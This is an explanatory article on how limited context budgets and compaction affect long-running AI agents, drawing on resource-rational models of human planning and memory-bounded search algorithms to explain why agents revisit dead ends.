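# How bounded working memory shapes the planning and mistakes of long-running AI agents

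## What do working memory, context budgets and resource rationality mean?

Working memory is the small store of information that a person holds in mind and works on during a task. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by repeatedly choosing an action, such as running a command or searching the web, and reading the result. Engineers use "working memory" for the text the model can read when it chooses an action. An agent that works for hours produces more text than it can read, or read well, at every step, so it has to act on a shortened record of its past. People face a similar shortage when they plan something complicated, and psychologists have built mathematical models of how a planner should behave when memory is scarce. This approach is called resource rationality. It implies particular mistakes, chiefly returning to dead ends and settling on a course too early. Experiments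 on long-running agents can show whether agents make them too.

### Working memory in people

Human working memory is small and short-lived. Finley (2025), in *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*, says its contents last about 15 to 20 seconds before they decay or other material interferes with them, unless the person rehearses them. The psychologist George Miller estimated its capacity at seven items, give or take two, and Nelson Cowan later lowered the estimate to four, give or take one. An item here is a chunk, meaning anything that long-term memory lets a person treat as a unit. The digits 1, 9, 4 and 5 are four chunks for a small child but one for somebody who reads them as a year. Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch called it "working" memory because people use its contents for tasks such as reasoning or following a sentence. Some researchers measure capacity in bits instead of chunks, where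 a bit is the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Jakob and Gershman (2023), in *Rate-distortion theory of neural coding and its implications for working memory*, treat memory as a noisy channel whose capacity is the most information that the remembered version can carry about the original.

### Why an agent's history needs a budget

The software around the model, its harness, carries out each action and selects the text the model receives next. The model's parameters stay fixed during a run (one attempt at a task), so the model has no record of earlier steps beyond the text the harness supplies. In the simplest design, the harness supplies everything: the instruction, the first action, the resulting observation, the second action, and so on. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) formalises a run as an alternating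 sequence of observations and actions, and each step lengthens that sequence.

*Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) puts a typical coding session at millions of tokens (words or fragments of words) and well over a hundred turns. If a model rereads the whole history at every step, the total amount it reads grows faster than the history itself. For example, if each step adds 5,000 tokens, the history is 500,000 tokens long after 100 steps, but the model has read about 25 million tokens in total.

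The context window sets the outer limit on an agent's working memory. Anthropic's Claude documentation, *Context windows*, defines it as all the text a model can refer to when it generates a response, including the response itself. Instructions, tool descriptions, tool results and the model's reasoning all take up space in the window. Claude Fable 5.2 and most of Anthropic's other recent models have windows of a million tokens. OpenAI's specification, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists that model's window as 1,050,000 tokens, of which the input can fill at most 922,000.

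Developers have reasons to stop an agent well short of that. Providers charge by the token, and although caching lowers the price of text the model has already processed, that text still occupies the window. A longer history also slows the agent, because each new token takes more computation to generate, as *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) notes. Accuracy can fall too. *Slipstream* (2026) cites measured drops of between 13.9 and 85 per cent as the text grew longer, even with all the relevant information still present. Engineers call this effect context rot.

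The harness therefore works to a context budget, a limit that somebody sets on how much text the model can see. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes a feature that by default starts shortening the history at 150,000 tokens, which is 15 per cent of a million-token window. *Compaction* from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, describes the institute's evaluation software, which by default waits until the text fills 90 per cent of the window. Neither default is obviously right, because a low threshold interrupts the agent more often and risks losing more information, while a high one slows down every step between interruptions.

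### What happens when the budget runs out

Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, write the arrangement as a single rule. Let z be the text that the agent can see before a step, a the action it takes, o the observation it gets back, B the budget in tokens, and C a procedure that shortens text to fit B. The text for the next step, z′, is then

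z′ = z + (a, o), if that is no longer than B;

z′ = C(z + (a, o)), if it is longer.

The plus sign means appending. For most of a run, the history grows. Then, at one step, a much shorter text replaces it. After that, the shorter text is the only record of the earlier steps available to the agent and to any later compression.

*RECAP* (2026) points out that an agent compressing its context for a second time is summarising a text that already contains its first summary. A detail missing from the first summary cannot appear in the second unless the agent has come across it again in the meantime. If each compression had an independent 90 per cent chance of keeping a given detail, the detail would have a 59 per cent chance of surviving five compressions. In practice, a detail that has survived one summary is probably more likely than that to survive the next, but the chance of losing it still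 grows with each compression.

The procedure C can take several forms, and the choice matters a lot. Suppose an agent has to find out why an online shop charges some customers twice. At step 10 it lengthens a timeout, runs the tests, and gets an error message about a missing transaction key. It undoes the change and starts reading the payment code. At step 60 the history reaches the context budget.

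Under *truncation*, the harness drops the oldest steps and keeps the recent ones word for word. The agent still has the payment code it read, but the timeout experiment is gone, and nothing the agent can see shows that it took place. Truncation usually keeps the original instruction. UK AISI's version, for example, keeps it along with 80 per cent of the conversation by default.

*Compression*, which many systems call compaction, replaces the history with a shorter text, usually a summary written by a language model. Here it might read: "Lengthening the timeout did not help. The fault is probably in the retry code." This summary keeps the failure but omits the missing key, and little distinguishes the guess about the retry code from the test result. What a summary keeps depends heavily on the developer's instructions. Anthropic's default instruction covers anything helpful, "including the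 state, next steps, learnings etc.", while UK AISI's lists the task, the current state, important discoveries, next steps and context worth preserving. OpenAI returns an encrypted item that it does not intend people to interpret, so a developer cannot read it to find out what was left out.

UK AISI's software can also clear old tool results while keeping the record of the agent's actions. By default, it keeps the three most recent results. The agent in the example would see that it had changed the timeout and run the tests, but not the test results.

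*Retrieval* relies on external memory, meaning files, databases or notes outside the visible text. Suppose the agent had written "timeout change fails, transaction key missing" in a notes file at step 11. The line stays on disk whatever the harness cuts, but it can't affect the next decision until the agent opens the file or the harness fetches the line. Hu and colleagues distinguish three operations: forming a memory from what has just happened, revising the store by merging or discarding entries, and retrieving what suits the present step. Any of them can fail while the others work. UK AISI's software helps with the first by warning the model shortly before a compression, so that it can save what it needs.

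Agents also differ in when they compress their history. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* distinguishes reactive compression, which happens when the text approaches the limit, from periodic compression, which happens after a set number of turns or tokens, whatever the agent is doing. In one web-research run, a periodic summary interrupted a line of reasoning and erased four facts that the agent had already verified. The practical test of any compression scheme is whether the agent can still finish the job. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) applies this test by taking runs that succeeded, compressing the history partway through, and having the agent continue from there.

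### The resource-rational objective

In classical decision theory, a rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, and the theory ignores the time and mental resources that thinking uses. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, propose a standard that a limited mind can meet, because it compares only the strategies that a given brain can execute. The resource-rational strategy is the one that maximises the expected utility of the result minus the expected opportunity cost of the time and mental resources it uses, which are then unavailable for the next decision.

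Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, split the cost in two, which makes the role of memory easier to see:

V = E[U] − α × (cost of computation) − β × (cost of representation).

V is the value of a way of planning, E[U] is the expected utility of the plan it produces, and α and β are the weights on the two penalties, computation and representation. The test case is a maze with scattered walls. Utility is the negative of the route's length, computation is the number of positions the planner examines, and representation is the number of obstacles it keeps in memory.

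In an invented example, a thorough planner keeps ten walls in mind, examines 30 positions and finds a route of 12 steps. A sparing planner keeps three walls in mind, examines 20 positions and finds a route of 14 steps. The score subtracts the number of steps, α for each position examined and β for each wall kept in mind. With α at 0.05 and β at 0.5, the thorough planner scores −12 − 1.5 − 5 = −18.5 and the sparing one scores −14 − 1 − 1.5 = −16.5, so the sparing planner does better despite its longer route. If β is 0.1 instead, the thorough planner does better, with −14.5 against −15.3. Whether ignoring a wall is a mistake therefore depends on the size of β, the penalty for remembering it.

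The same objective applies to an agent with little change. Utility is success at the task, computation is the tokens the model reads and generates, and representation is the amount of history kept in its context.

The planner doesn't have to solve the equation itself. Lieder and Griffiths propose that evolution, learning and cognitive development have already found good strategies for most human decisions, which people then simply use. An agent's strategies come from training and from the engineers who choose its budgets and write its summary instructions. Lieder and Griffiths also present resource rationality as a method for building models, and they think it is too early to know how resource-rational people really are. When a model's predictions fail, their procedure lets the researcher revise the assumptions about the resources that thinking uses and test the model again. This is a sensible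 way to learn about a mind, but it also makes a good fit easier to achieve, so a successful prediction is stronger evidence if the researcher fixed those assumptions before looking at the behaviour.

### A hard limit and a price on memory

"Limited memory" can mean that there is only so much of it, or that using it costs something. The two lead to different behaviour.

Under a hard limit, using more memory carries no penalty until none is left. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* describes two versions of this idea in psychology. The "slots" theory holds that a person can store about four items and guesses about the rest. The "resource" theory holds that all items share one pool, so each becomes less precise as more are added. If the pool is fixed and people divide it evenly, doubling the number of items should halve the precision of each, but the data often don't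 match this prediction.

van den Berg and Ma (2018), in *A resource-rational theory of set size effects in human visual working memory*, replace the fixed pool with a price. In their model the brain minimises the expected cost of errors plus λ times the cost of storage, and no ceiling appears anywhere. Take a single item that the experimenter will ask about with probability p. Suppose that the first bit of effort spent on storing it would reduce the cost of error, if the question came, at a rate of 0.2 per unit, and that a unit of storage costs 0.01. Storing the item pays only if p × 0.2 exceeds 0.01, that is, if p is above 5 per cent. Returns diminish after the first unit, so below that threshold the best policy is to store nothing about the item, however much room there is. The total amount stored can also rise or fall as the number of items changes, and van den Berg and Ma found support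 for this in their analysis of nine experiments. They suggest that what look like limits of memory may partly be economies.

A limit on memory and a penalty for using it are closely related mathematically. Jakob and Gershman start with the problem of minimising error under a limit on the number of bits, then rewrite it as minimising a weighted sum of bits and error. With the right weight, both problems have the same solution, so we can't tell them apart from behaviour in one unchanging situation. When the situation changes, a system with a fixed limit still stores the same number of bits, so the weight has to change, whereas a system with a fixed weight stores more or fewer bits.

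Agents face both a hard limit on context and a penalty for using more of it. A request to Anthropic's models that exceeds the context window returns an error, and longer contexts add token charges and delays. Developers choose a context budget largely because of those charges and delays, but they impose it as a hard limit. Under the update rule above, useless text carries no penalty until the total reaches B, whereas a planner penalized for every token it kept would start discarding such text at the first step.

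### How a context window differs from human working memory

| | Human working memory | An agent's visible context |
|---|---|---|
| Size | About four chunks | Up to about a million tokens, often far fewer under a budget |
| Form | Chunks that draw their meaning from long-term memory, with varying precision | Exact text, until the harness alters it |
| Loss | Within seconds, through decay or interference, unless the person rehearses | None through the passage of time; a large part in one step when the budget runs out |
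| Copying | No direct way to copy the contents into another brain | The harness can save, restore or duplicate the text |

The sizes of human working memory and a model's context window have no common unit. A chunk can stand for a whole chess position and a token for half a word, so the ratio between four chunks and a million tokens means very little. The window's size also doesn't measure the model's effective capacity, which is how much of the text it can use correctly. Researchers have begun to probe that capacity with tests borrowed from psychology.

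How suddenly information is lost may matter as much as how much is lost. Someone starting to forget a phone number can usually tell, and repeats it. Most models get no comparable signal about how much space they have left. Anthropic, for example, sends a running count to only two of its models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. But compression need not destroy the history. UK AISI's software keeps all of it outside the model's view, where people can read it after the run.

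Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, attributes much of what is distinctive about human thought, including breaking problems into subgoals, to limits on time, computation and communication. He expects machines to resemble people in these respects only where they share those limits. A context budget imposes a roughly similar limit on an agent, which is the reason for trying models of human planning on agents.

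## How do people plan when a problem exceeds their memory?

A chess player with 30 legal moves, facing an opponent with 30 replies to each, would have to examine 900 positions to see one move ahead for each side and 810,000 to see two. Since Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's work on problem solving, psychologists have mostly explained human planning as a way of examining fewer sequences of moves, by looking only a few steps ahead or dropping lines that seem unpromising. This reduces computation, but the planner still has to keep the whole board in mind, and in some models a search tree with hundreds of positions as well. In *Decompose, Deduce, and Dispose*, Cheyette, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that this is far more than people seem able to hold, since memory experiments suggest a capacity between a few bits and a few tens of bits. Their model, and two others that psychologists have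 tested on mazes, are built around limited memory instead.

### Solving a problem in pieces

Cheyette and colleagues' model plays Minesweeper. In this game, the number on an open square shows how many neighbouring squares hide a mine, and the player combines these numbers to work out which hidden squares are safe. Fifteen hidden squares allow 32,768 arrangements of mines and empty squares. The model works on a few squares at a time instead of considering every arrangement. It uses a reasoner with a small memory and a planner that chooses what the reasoner takes in next.

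The reasoner's memory is a buffer that lists the arrangements still possible for the squares under consideration. Taking in another number has three steps:

1. The reasoner adds that number's hidden neighbours to the squares under consideration.
2. It extends the listed arrangements to cover the new squares and deletes any that contradict a number.
3. If the list is now too big for the buffer, it drops arrangements at random, with the same probability for each, until the list should fit.

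The size of a list depends on how many arrangements it contains and how many it could have contained. A list of *a* arrangements of *v* squares takes

bits = log₂ (2ᵛ choose *a*),

where 2ᵛ is the number of conceivable arrangements and "choose" counts the different lists of length *a* that one could draw from them. Suppose a number shows that two of four hidden squares contain mines. Six of the 16 conceivable arrangements fit. There are 8,008 ways to choose six things from 16, and the base-2 logarithm of 8,008 is 13.0, so the list takes 13.0 bits. Two mines among five squares leave ten of 32 arrangements, and that list takes 25.9 bits.

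Cheyette and colleagues fitted the model to people's games and estimated a memory capacity of 13.8 bits, just enough for the four-square list. To fit the five-square list, the model has to drop each arrangement with about 65 per cent probability, leaving three or four of the ten on average. A second number can also shorten the list. If it touches only two of the four squares and both must hold mines, one arrangement remains, the list takes 4 bits, and the other two squares are safe. A player with little memory therefore benefits from using the numbers in an order that identifies mined or safe squares early.

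The planner chooses that order. At each step it compares taking in each available number with clearing the buffer and starting on another part of the board. Continuing has the value

Q = E[information gained − *f* × information forgotten − *t* × time],

where *f* and *t* are weights, and starting over has the value zero. The planner usually picks the option with the highest value, so it tends to abandon a line of thought once every way of continuing looks likely to cost more than it yields. Cheyette and colleagues call it metacognitive, meaning that it takes account of its own thinking. Before choosing, it simulates the reasoner to estimate how much each option would make it forget.

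### How forgetting can look like progress

The model measures information gained by how much the list of arrangements shrinks, so halving the list counts as one bit. The list shrinks when logic rules arrangements out, but also when memory overflows and arrangements that might be right are lost. If *f* is zero, the planner counts both as progress.

One of the five squares in the example holds a mine in four of the ten arrangements. If the model by chance drops those four and keeps at least one of the others, every arrangement left in the buffer shows the square as empty, so the model marks it safe. With the probabilities above, this happens about one time in six. The model can't detect the possible mine from what remains in the buffer, because only the dropped arrangements had a mine in that square.

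With *f* at 1, the penalty for forgetting cancels the false gain, and only what logic removes counts as progress. Cheyette and colleagues simulated both versions with capacities from 5 to 40 bits, and the version that did not account for forgetting made substantially more errors. The value of *f* that best fitted people was 0.71. Taken literally, this means that people allow for most of their forgetting but mistake almost 30 per cent of it for progress. I would not rely on the exact figure, because the model assumes that people know how much they have forgotten, and Cheyette and colleagues expect people's actual estimates to be noisy and biased.

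An agent can end up in the same position as the version that did not account for its forgetting. Suppose the agent has five possible causes of a bug in its context, and the summary that replaces its history names only one. Unless the summary mentions that there were others, that cause looks like the only one left after the rest were ruled out.

### Minesweeper with and without notes

Cheyette and colleagues tested the model in two experiments, using the same 12 boards of seven by seven squares. They recruited 114 people for the first and excluded 11 for poor accuracy or very fast answers. Participants saw one hidden square highlighted at a time, judged whether it held a mine, and then saw the answer. The answers stayed on the board for one group and disappeared for the other. Each person played half the boards in an order that kept memory demands low and half in an order that raised them.

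At the start of a board, the odds of a correct answer were less than half as high in the harder order as in the easier one. Hiding earlier answers made no detectable difference then, when there was little to remember. As the game went on, people who couldn't see the earlier answers became less accurate, while those who could see them stayed as accurate in the easier order and improved in the harder one. Both groups had received the same information, so the widening gap is good evidence that memory was limiting accuracy and that leaving intermediate results on the board eased that limit. External memory is meant to ease the same limit for an agent.

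In the second experiment, 55 people solved the boards in any order they liked, but saw the numbers only through a three-by-three window that they moved with the mouse. They averaged 92 per cent accuracy and 141 seconds per board. Cheyette and colleagues fitted several versions of the model to half the data and tested them on the other half. They scored each version by its log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability it gave to what people did. Removing the penalty for time lowered the log-likelihood by 2,331, removing the penalty for forgetting by 9,915, and removing the memory limit by 30,544. The memory limit therefore matters most to the fit, followed by the penalty for forgetting, which represents awareness of that limit.

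The model is better at predicting how many mistakes people make than where they make them. The correlation between model and people was 0.87 for the average number of errors at each point in the game, but 0.49 for the chance of an error on a particular square. A buffer of 13.8 bits can hold the possibilities left by any single number with four hidden neighbours, but not those left by a number with five, unless that number determines all five. This limit resembles Cowan's estimate of four chunks, but the 13.8-bit figure depends on the assumption that people store lists of arrangements. A model that stored the same knowledge in another form would give a different figure.

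### Leaving out what doesn't matter

The Minesweeper player sets most of the board aside and comes back to it. People can also ignore parts of a problem for good. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, call the simplified version that a person plans with a construal, and propose that people choose the one with the highest value:

value of representation = utility of the resulting plan − number of obstacles represented.

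This is the resource-rational objective without a penalty for computation. The task is a grid maze with scattered obstacles, all of them visible. To score a construal, the model takes a subset of the obstacles, works out the best plan as though no others existed, and then evaluates that plan in the real maze. It subtracts one point for each step and one for each obstacle in the subset, so an obstacle is roughly worth representing if knowing about it saves more than one step. An obstacle in a far corner usually isn't worth representing, but one across the obvious route is, because a planner who left it out would walk into it.

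In the first experiment, 161 people steered a dot through 12 mazes with seven obstacles each and then rated how aware they had been of every obstacle. The ratings matched the model's predictions. But people might just notice the obstacles they pass, so Ho and colleagues designed further mazes in which some obstacles were far from the best route but decisive in choosing it. The obstacles vanished when the person started to move. Afterwards, the person saw two obstacles and had to say which had been in the maze. The model predicted both how accurately people answered and how confident they were.

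Two control groups tested whether looking or moving, rather than planning, had shaped people's memories. One group saw the same patterns for the same time while doing an unrelated task. The other followed a trail of breadcrumbs along an earlier participant's path. Even after Ho and colleagues accounted for both groups' answers, the model still helped to explain what the planners remembered. In another version of the task, obstacles stayed hidden until people uncovered them with the mouse, and people tended to uncover those to which the model assigned high value. Ho and colleagues also compared the model with ten other predictors, including distance from the route and two standard search algorithms. On every measure, the model was one of the two predictors whose removal worsened the fit most.

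People remember rewards selectively, as they do obstacles. In *A Variational Neural Network Model of Resource-Rational Reward Encoding in Human Planning*, Ying, Callaway and colleagues showed people six rewards on a branching map, one at a time for 1.5 seconds each. The 98 people in the analysis chose a path and then tried to recall some of the rewards. They were more precise about rewards on the better paths and those close in value to the alternative at the same fork, where a small error could change the choice. The correlations were weak, mostly between 0.1 and 0.2. A neural network trained to make good use of limited memory remembered the best path more precisely when the second-best path was close to it in value, but people did not show this predicted effect.

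Grids and small trees allow clean experiments but are very unlike most planning problems. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) applies value-guided construal to driving scenes. A driver who thinks only about the car being overtaken, and not about traffic in the passing lane, may plan a move that leads to a crash.

### The cost of finding a good simplification

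One problem with this account is that finding the best simplification can take much more computation than planning in full. To know exactly what a simplification is worth, the planner has to test the resulting plan against the full maze, and a planner that can do that doesn't need to simplify. With seven obstacles, Ho and colleagues' program planned with all 128 possible construals. With 17 obstacles, there would be 131,072.

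Ho and colleagues use the calculation to work out what an ideal planner with limited resources would represent. They don't claim that people do this calculation, and they leave open how people come close to the ideal. People may have learned from experience which details tend to matter. This fits Lieder and Griffiths' view that people mostly use strategies they already have. But the mazes were new to the participants, and Chen and colleagues argue that such learned estimates don't transfer easily to unfamiliar tasks.

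The proposed alternative, a "just-in-time" model, plans without comparing simplified versions of the maze. It starts with only the moving dot, the goal and a cross-shaped wall that appears in every maze. It plans a route based on these alone, then simulates following it. Before each step, it checks the next square against the maze on the screen. If an obstacle is in the way, the model adds it to memory and plans a new route from the dot's simulated position. The longer an obstacle goes unused, the more likely the model is to drop it from memory. When the simulated dot reaches the goal, the model has a route and a short list of obstacles from a single simulation.

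Chen and colleagues compared the two models on Ho and colleagues' maze data and on a new task in which people predicted where a ball would land after falling through an array of bumpers. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and what people did.

| Task and measure | Just-in-time | Value-guided construal |
|---|---|---|
| Maze: which obstacles people recalled | 0.95 | 0.93 |
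| Maze: which obstacles people uncovered, original mazes | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Maze: which obstacles people uncovered, mazes with distant but decisive obstacles | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Falling ball: which bumpers people recalled | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Falling ball: bumpers chosen to separate the models | 0.84 | −0.65 |

The recall results barely distinguish the models, whose predictions are highly correlated, but the experiment in the last row does. Chen and colleagues showed 50 people scenes built around two unusual kinds of bumper. The ball was certain to hit the first kind but would have landed in the same place without it, so under value-guided construal, people have no reason to remember it. The ball had only about an even chance of hitting the second kind, but a hit would change where it landed. People remembered the first kind better, as the just-in-time model predicts. Chen and colleagues kept the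 settings they had fitted to the previous experiment, so the result doesn't come from refitting.

A control experiment with 100 people suggests that participants weren't simply remembering what caught their eye. Chen and colleagues added a teleporter to each scene and made a second version by swapping its entrance and exit, which left the picture almost unchanged but sent the ball on a different course. People recognised the correct position of 69 per cent of the objects that the ball would hit, but did no better than chance for objects it would miss.

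So people seem to remember what they ran into while imagining the plan, which is not always the most useful information. An agent's history before compression has a similar bias, since it records what the agent happened to try and the results it got.

The just-in-time model also needs little computation and memory. Chen and colleagues generated 40 random mazes and scored several planners on route length, computation and memory together, varying the weight given to the last two. The just-in-time planner scored best under most weightings, and on average it represented fewer obstacles than value-guided construal did. Value-guided construal scored best only when computation had no weight and memory had little. When computation had a high weight and memory a low one, the best policy was to represent every obstacle from the start, presumably because a planner that knows about all of them doesn't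 have to keep revising its route. The same could be true of an agent that can easily keep its whole history.

Planning with only part of the scene in memory depends on being able to look again. In both tasks the scene is static and stays in view, so a forgotten wall is still visible when the imagined route reaches it. Objects also affect only others nearby. The model has no fixed memory capacity, which Chen and colleagues think could matter with far more objects. They suggest that the same process might work for abstract reasoning, including choosing subproblems in Minesweeper, but they haven't tested this.

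### Looking less far ahead

A plan also takes less memory if it covers fewer steps. Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, asked people to trace a path through a grid that collected every gem without visiting any point twice. Solving the 90 problems required looking between one and eight gems ahead, depending on the problem. The analysis covered what 65 people did before they first backtracked. At each level of difficulty, the planner that most often matched their behavior was the one that looked just far enough ahead to solve the problem. Nobody had told the participants how far that was. The experiment can't show whether they judged it from the layout at a glance or tried short plans first and lengthened them. Their choices also became more erratic on problems that required deeper plans.

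Planning further ahead can leave less time to revise the plan. Snider, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Prospective Optimization with Limited Resources*, had people touch a chain of discs scrolling down a screen, where larger discs earned more points and each choice restricted the next. At the slower speed, people scored about as well as an ideal player that looked four rows ahead and replanned at every step. A player that looked five rows ahead matched them only if it replanned less often, every three or four steps. People seem to have had a roughly fixed capacity for planning, which they could use to look further ahead or to replan more often.

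A short horizon also explains behaviour in a setting closer to everyday life. Kryven, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Approximate planning in spatial search*, had people search mazes for a hidden exit, and found that a planner that gave less weight to later steps best explained how their searches differed from the ideal. Kryven and colleagues also describe earlier experiments in which people paid to uncover rewards on a branching map before choosing a route, and balanced the expected reward against the cost of uncovering more. The uncovered rewards stayed on the screen, so these experiments show how people limit their thinking but provide little evidence about memory.

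A planner can also plan further ahead by skipping steps. *Model-based hierarchical reinforcement learning and human action control* describes simulated planners that tended to lose track of their position when they planned a long series of actions. Jumping from one subgoal to the next shortened the series, and in some cases the planners succeeded only by doing this.

People also cut off whole branches of a plan, which is called pruning. In an experiment reported in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012), people moved between six boxes, gaining or losing points with each move, and had to plan two to eight moves ahead. With two options per move, eight moves give 256 possible sequences. A model that evaluated every sequence to the end predicted 77 per cent of people's choices. In the best model, which predicted 91 per cent, people could stop evaluating a sequence partway,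 especially after a large loss, and were drawn towards boxes that had usually paid off.

Three groups faced large losses of different sizes. Pruning did not lower the best score available to people who faced a loss of 140 points, because an equally good route always avoided the loss. For those who faced a loss of 100 or 70, the best route sometimes went through the loss to a bigger gain, but they still pruned. Snider and colleagues found no such pruning. Their participants seemed to compare every path within a limited distance, and neither favored the largest discs nor avoided the smallest. The tasks may explain the difference, since a small disc is a poor reward but not a large loss. *Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities and probability discounting* reports that people also pruned branches that were unlikely to occur.

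Huys and colleagues interpret pruning after a loss as a reflex, because it persisted even when it lowered people's scores. Participants could overcome it when they had only a few moves to plan. When the same moves came at the end of a longer sequence, they tended to avoid the loss and miss the gain that followed.

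## Why would a planner with limited memory return to dead ends?

The planners described so far save memory by leaving things out. If a planner leaves out a failed attempt, nothing prevents it from making the same attempt again. How much this hurts performance depends on how many failures the planner keeps in memory and how strongly it favors some options over others.

### Ten routes, one of them right

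Suppose ten routes look equally good and only one leads to the goal. The planner tries one route at a time, remembers its last *k* failures, and picks at random from the rest. With *N* routes, the expected number of trials is

k(k + 1)/(2N) + (N − k).

When *k* = 4, the planner always makes a first trial, then makes a second with probability 0.9, a third with 0.8 and a fourth with 0.7, for an average of 3.4 trials. The probability that all four fail is 0.6. The planner's record is then full, so each new failure replaces an old one and there are always six routes to choose from. Finding the right one takes another six trials on average, which adds 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 trials and brings the overall average to 7.

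| Failures remembered | Expected trials | Repeats among them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 9.1 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 8.3 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 7 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 6.1 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 0 |

However many failures it can remember, the planner tries 5.5 different routes on average, and the remaining trials are repeats. Remembering one failure instead of none prevents an average of 0.9 repeats, while remembering nine instead of eight prevents only 0.1.

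Most planners prefer some routes to others, and this can greatly increase the number of trials that forgetting adds. Suppose a planner picks the correct route with probability 0.02 on every trial and divides the other 98 per cent evenly among nine wrong routes. With no record of its failures, it needs 50 trials on average, about 41 of which repeat routes that have already failed. Remembering four failures reduces the average to 29, and remembering all of them reduces it to 8.6. Forgetting matters much less if the planner tends to pick the correct route. A planner that picks it half the time needs 2 trials on average with no record and 1.9 with a complete one.

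A planner that follows a strict ranking and always tries the highest-ranked route it doesn't remember failing may never finish. If it can remember only four failures, it tries its top five routes, forgets that the first one failed, and tries it again, so it keeps cycling through those five and never reaches the sixth.

If compression removes the record of a failed action but leaves the rest of the text much the same, a language model will tend to favour that action again. Its choices are usually somewhat random, though, so it may still try something else.

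### Search programs that forget

Computer scientists met the same problem in programs that search for the shortest route to a goal. For each position, such a program adds the distance covered so far to an estimate of the distance remaining, then examines the position with the lowest total next. The standard method, A*, keeps in memory every position it has generated. Russell notes in *Efficient memory-bounded search methods* that a good program for the 15-puzzle, a sliding-tile game, could fill a 64-megabyte workstation's memory in under ten minutes.

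*Iterative deepening* needs very little memory. The program searches everything up to some limit, discards what it found, raises the limit and starts over. IDA*, the version that uses cost estimates, re-examines all the earlier positions on each pass and adds one new layer. The repetition is modest if many positions share the same estimated total cost, because each layer is then large. If every position has a different total, each pass adds only one position, and reaching the thousandth takes 1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = 500,500 examinations.

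Lovinger and Zhang (2017), in *Enhanced Simplified Memory-bounded A Star (SMA*+)*, compared IDA* with A* on sliding puzzles and large mazes. On the puzzles, IDA* examined 2.4 times as many positions as A*. On the mazes, A* examined about 40,000 positions on average, while IDA* examined 460 million on the one maze for which they give a count. Distances in the mazes take many different values, the condition Russell identified as dangerous.

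SMA*, which Russell introduced, uses whatever memory is available. When memory is full, it discards the branch that looks worst but saves that branch's estimated cost at the point where the branch began. It keeps no record of what the branch contained, so if everything else comes to look worse than the saved estimate, it has to generate the branch again.

A teaching example in MIT's *6.034 Artificial Intelligence* (2004) gives the program room for three positions. The program starts at A and can go to B or G. B looks worse, so the program drops it and saves B's estimated cost, 15, at A. It then explores beyond G, where the best remaining estimate is 24. Since 15 is lower, the program regenerates B and reaches a goal beyond it at a cost of 20.

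Such reversals are common because the estimates are optimistic. To guarantee the shortest path, these programs use estimates that never exceed the true remaining distance. As a program looks further into a branch, it replaces part of the estimate with actual distances, so the branch's total tends to rise and a branch the program had set aside starts to look better. Russell argues that in very large problems, the most promising path will change with every step. A* can switch without repeating work because it keeps both branches in memory. A program with room for only one must rebuild the other each time it switches. If it alternates between two branches and gets one step further on each visit, ten visits to each produce 20 new steps but require 110 steps of work.

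An agent with two theories about a bug could alternate between them in the same way if each summary kept only the theory the agent was pursuing at the time. Switching theories may be reasonable given the evidence, but redoing the earlier tests is wasteful.

A planner can forget the contents of a branch without revisiting it endlessly. Lovinger and Zhang explain that the saved costs prevent infinite loops, and SMA* will find the lowest-cost route as long as its memory can hold that route. Saving one number per discarded branch is enough to guarantee progress, but the planner may still repeat work.

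Repeated work can rise sharply as memory shrinks. Russell ran SMA* on ten sliding puzzles with different amounts of memory. SMA* did no extra work when it had more than 32 per cent of the memory A* used. Across the whole range, work scaled roughly as memory to the power −1.33, so halving the memory multiplied the work by about 2.5. Lovinger and Zhang tested an improved version, SMA*+, on a map of random obstacles. It examined 10 per cent more positions than A* when it could hold 100,000 positions, and 79 per cent more when it could hold 50,000. On their sliding puzzles, however, cutting the limit from 100,000 to 5,000 made almost no difference. A smaller memory causes repetition only if the discarded branches later look promising again.

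A program can also avoid redoing work by never going back. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (Sharon, 2026) describes systems in which a language model proposes reasoning steps and a search program decides which to pursue. Some of these systems keep a fixed number of candidates at each stage and permanently discard the rest, so they can't recover if they discard the right one.

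### Water jugs and word mazes

Psychologists were modelling people's memory for visited positions by the 1970s. In a water-jug problem, the solver pours water between jugs until each holds a target amount, and every pour must either empty one jug or fill the other. Atwood and Polson (1976), in *A process model for water jug problems*, modelled people as choosing one move at a time, without planning ahead or setting subgoals, and found that the model accounted well for how people solved the problems. According to Howes and Payne (2001), in *The Strategic Use of Memory for Frequency and Recency in Search Control*, the model tracked how familiar each state was, and the more familiar a move, the less likely the model was to choose it.

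A simplified solver shows why familiarity matters. The jugs hold 8, 5 and 3 litres, the largest is full, and the goal is 4 litres in each of the two larger jugs. At each turn the solver makes the pour that minimises the total number of litres by which those two jugs miss their targets. From 8-0-0 it goes to 3-5-0, which misses by 2 litres, and then to 3-2-3. The best pour from there, by the same measure, leads back to 3-5-0. With no memory, the solver alternates between these two states for ever.

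Suppose instead that the solver can't return to any of the three states before the current one. It gets as far as 1-5-2, two pours from the goal, and then goes back to 3-5-0 because it has forgotten being there. From then on it cycles through the same five states. If it remembers four states, it solves the problem in seven pours. A memory one state too short traps this solver because the correct route leads away from states that look nearly finished.

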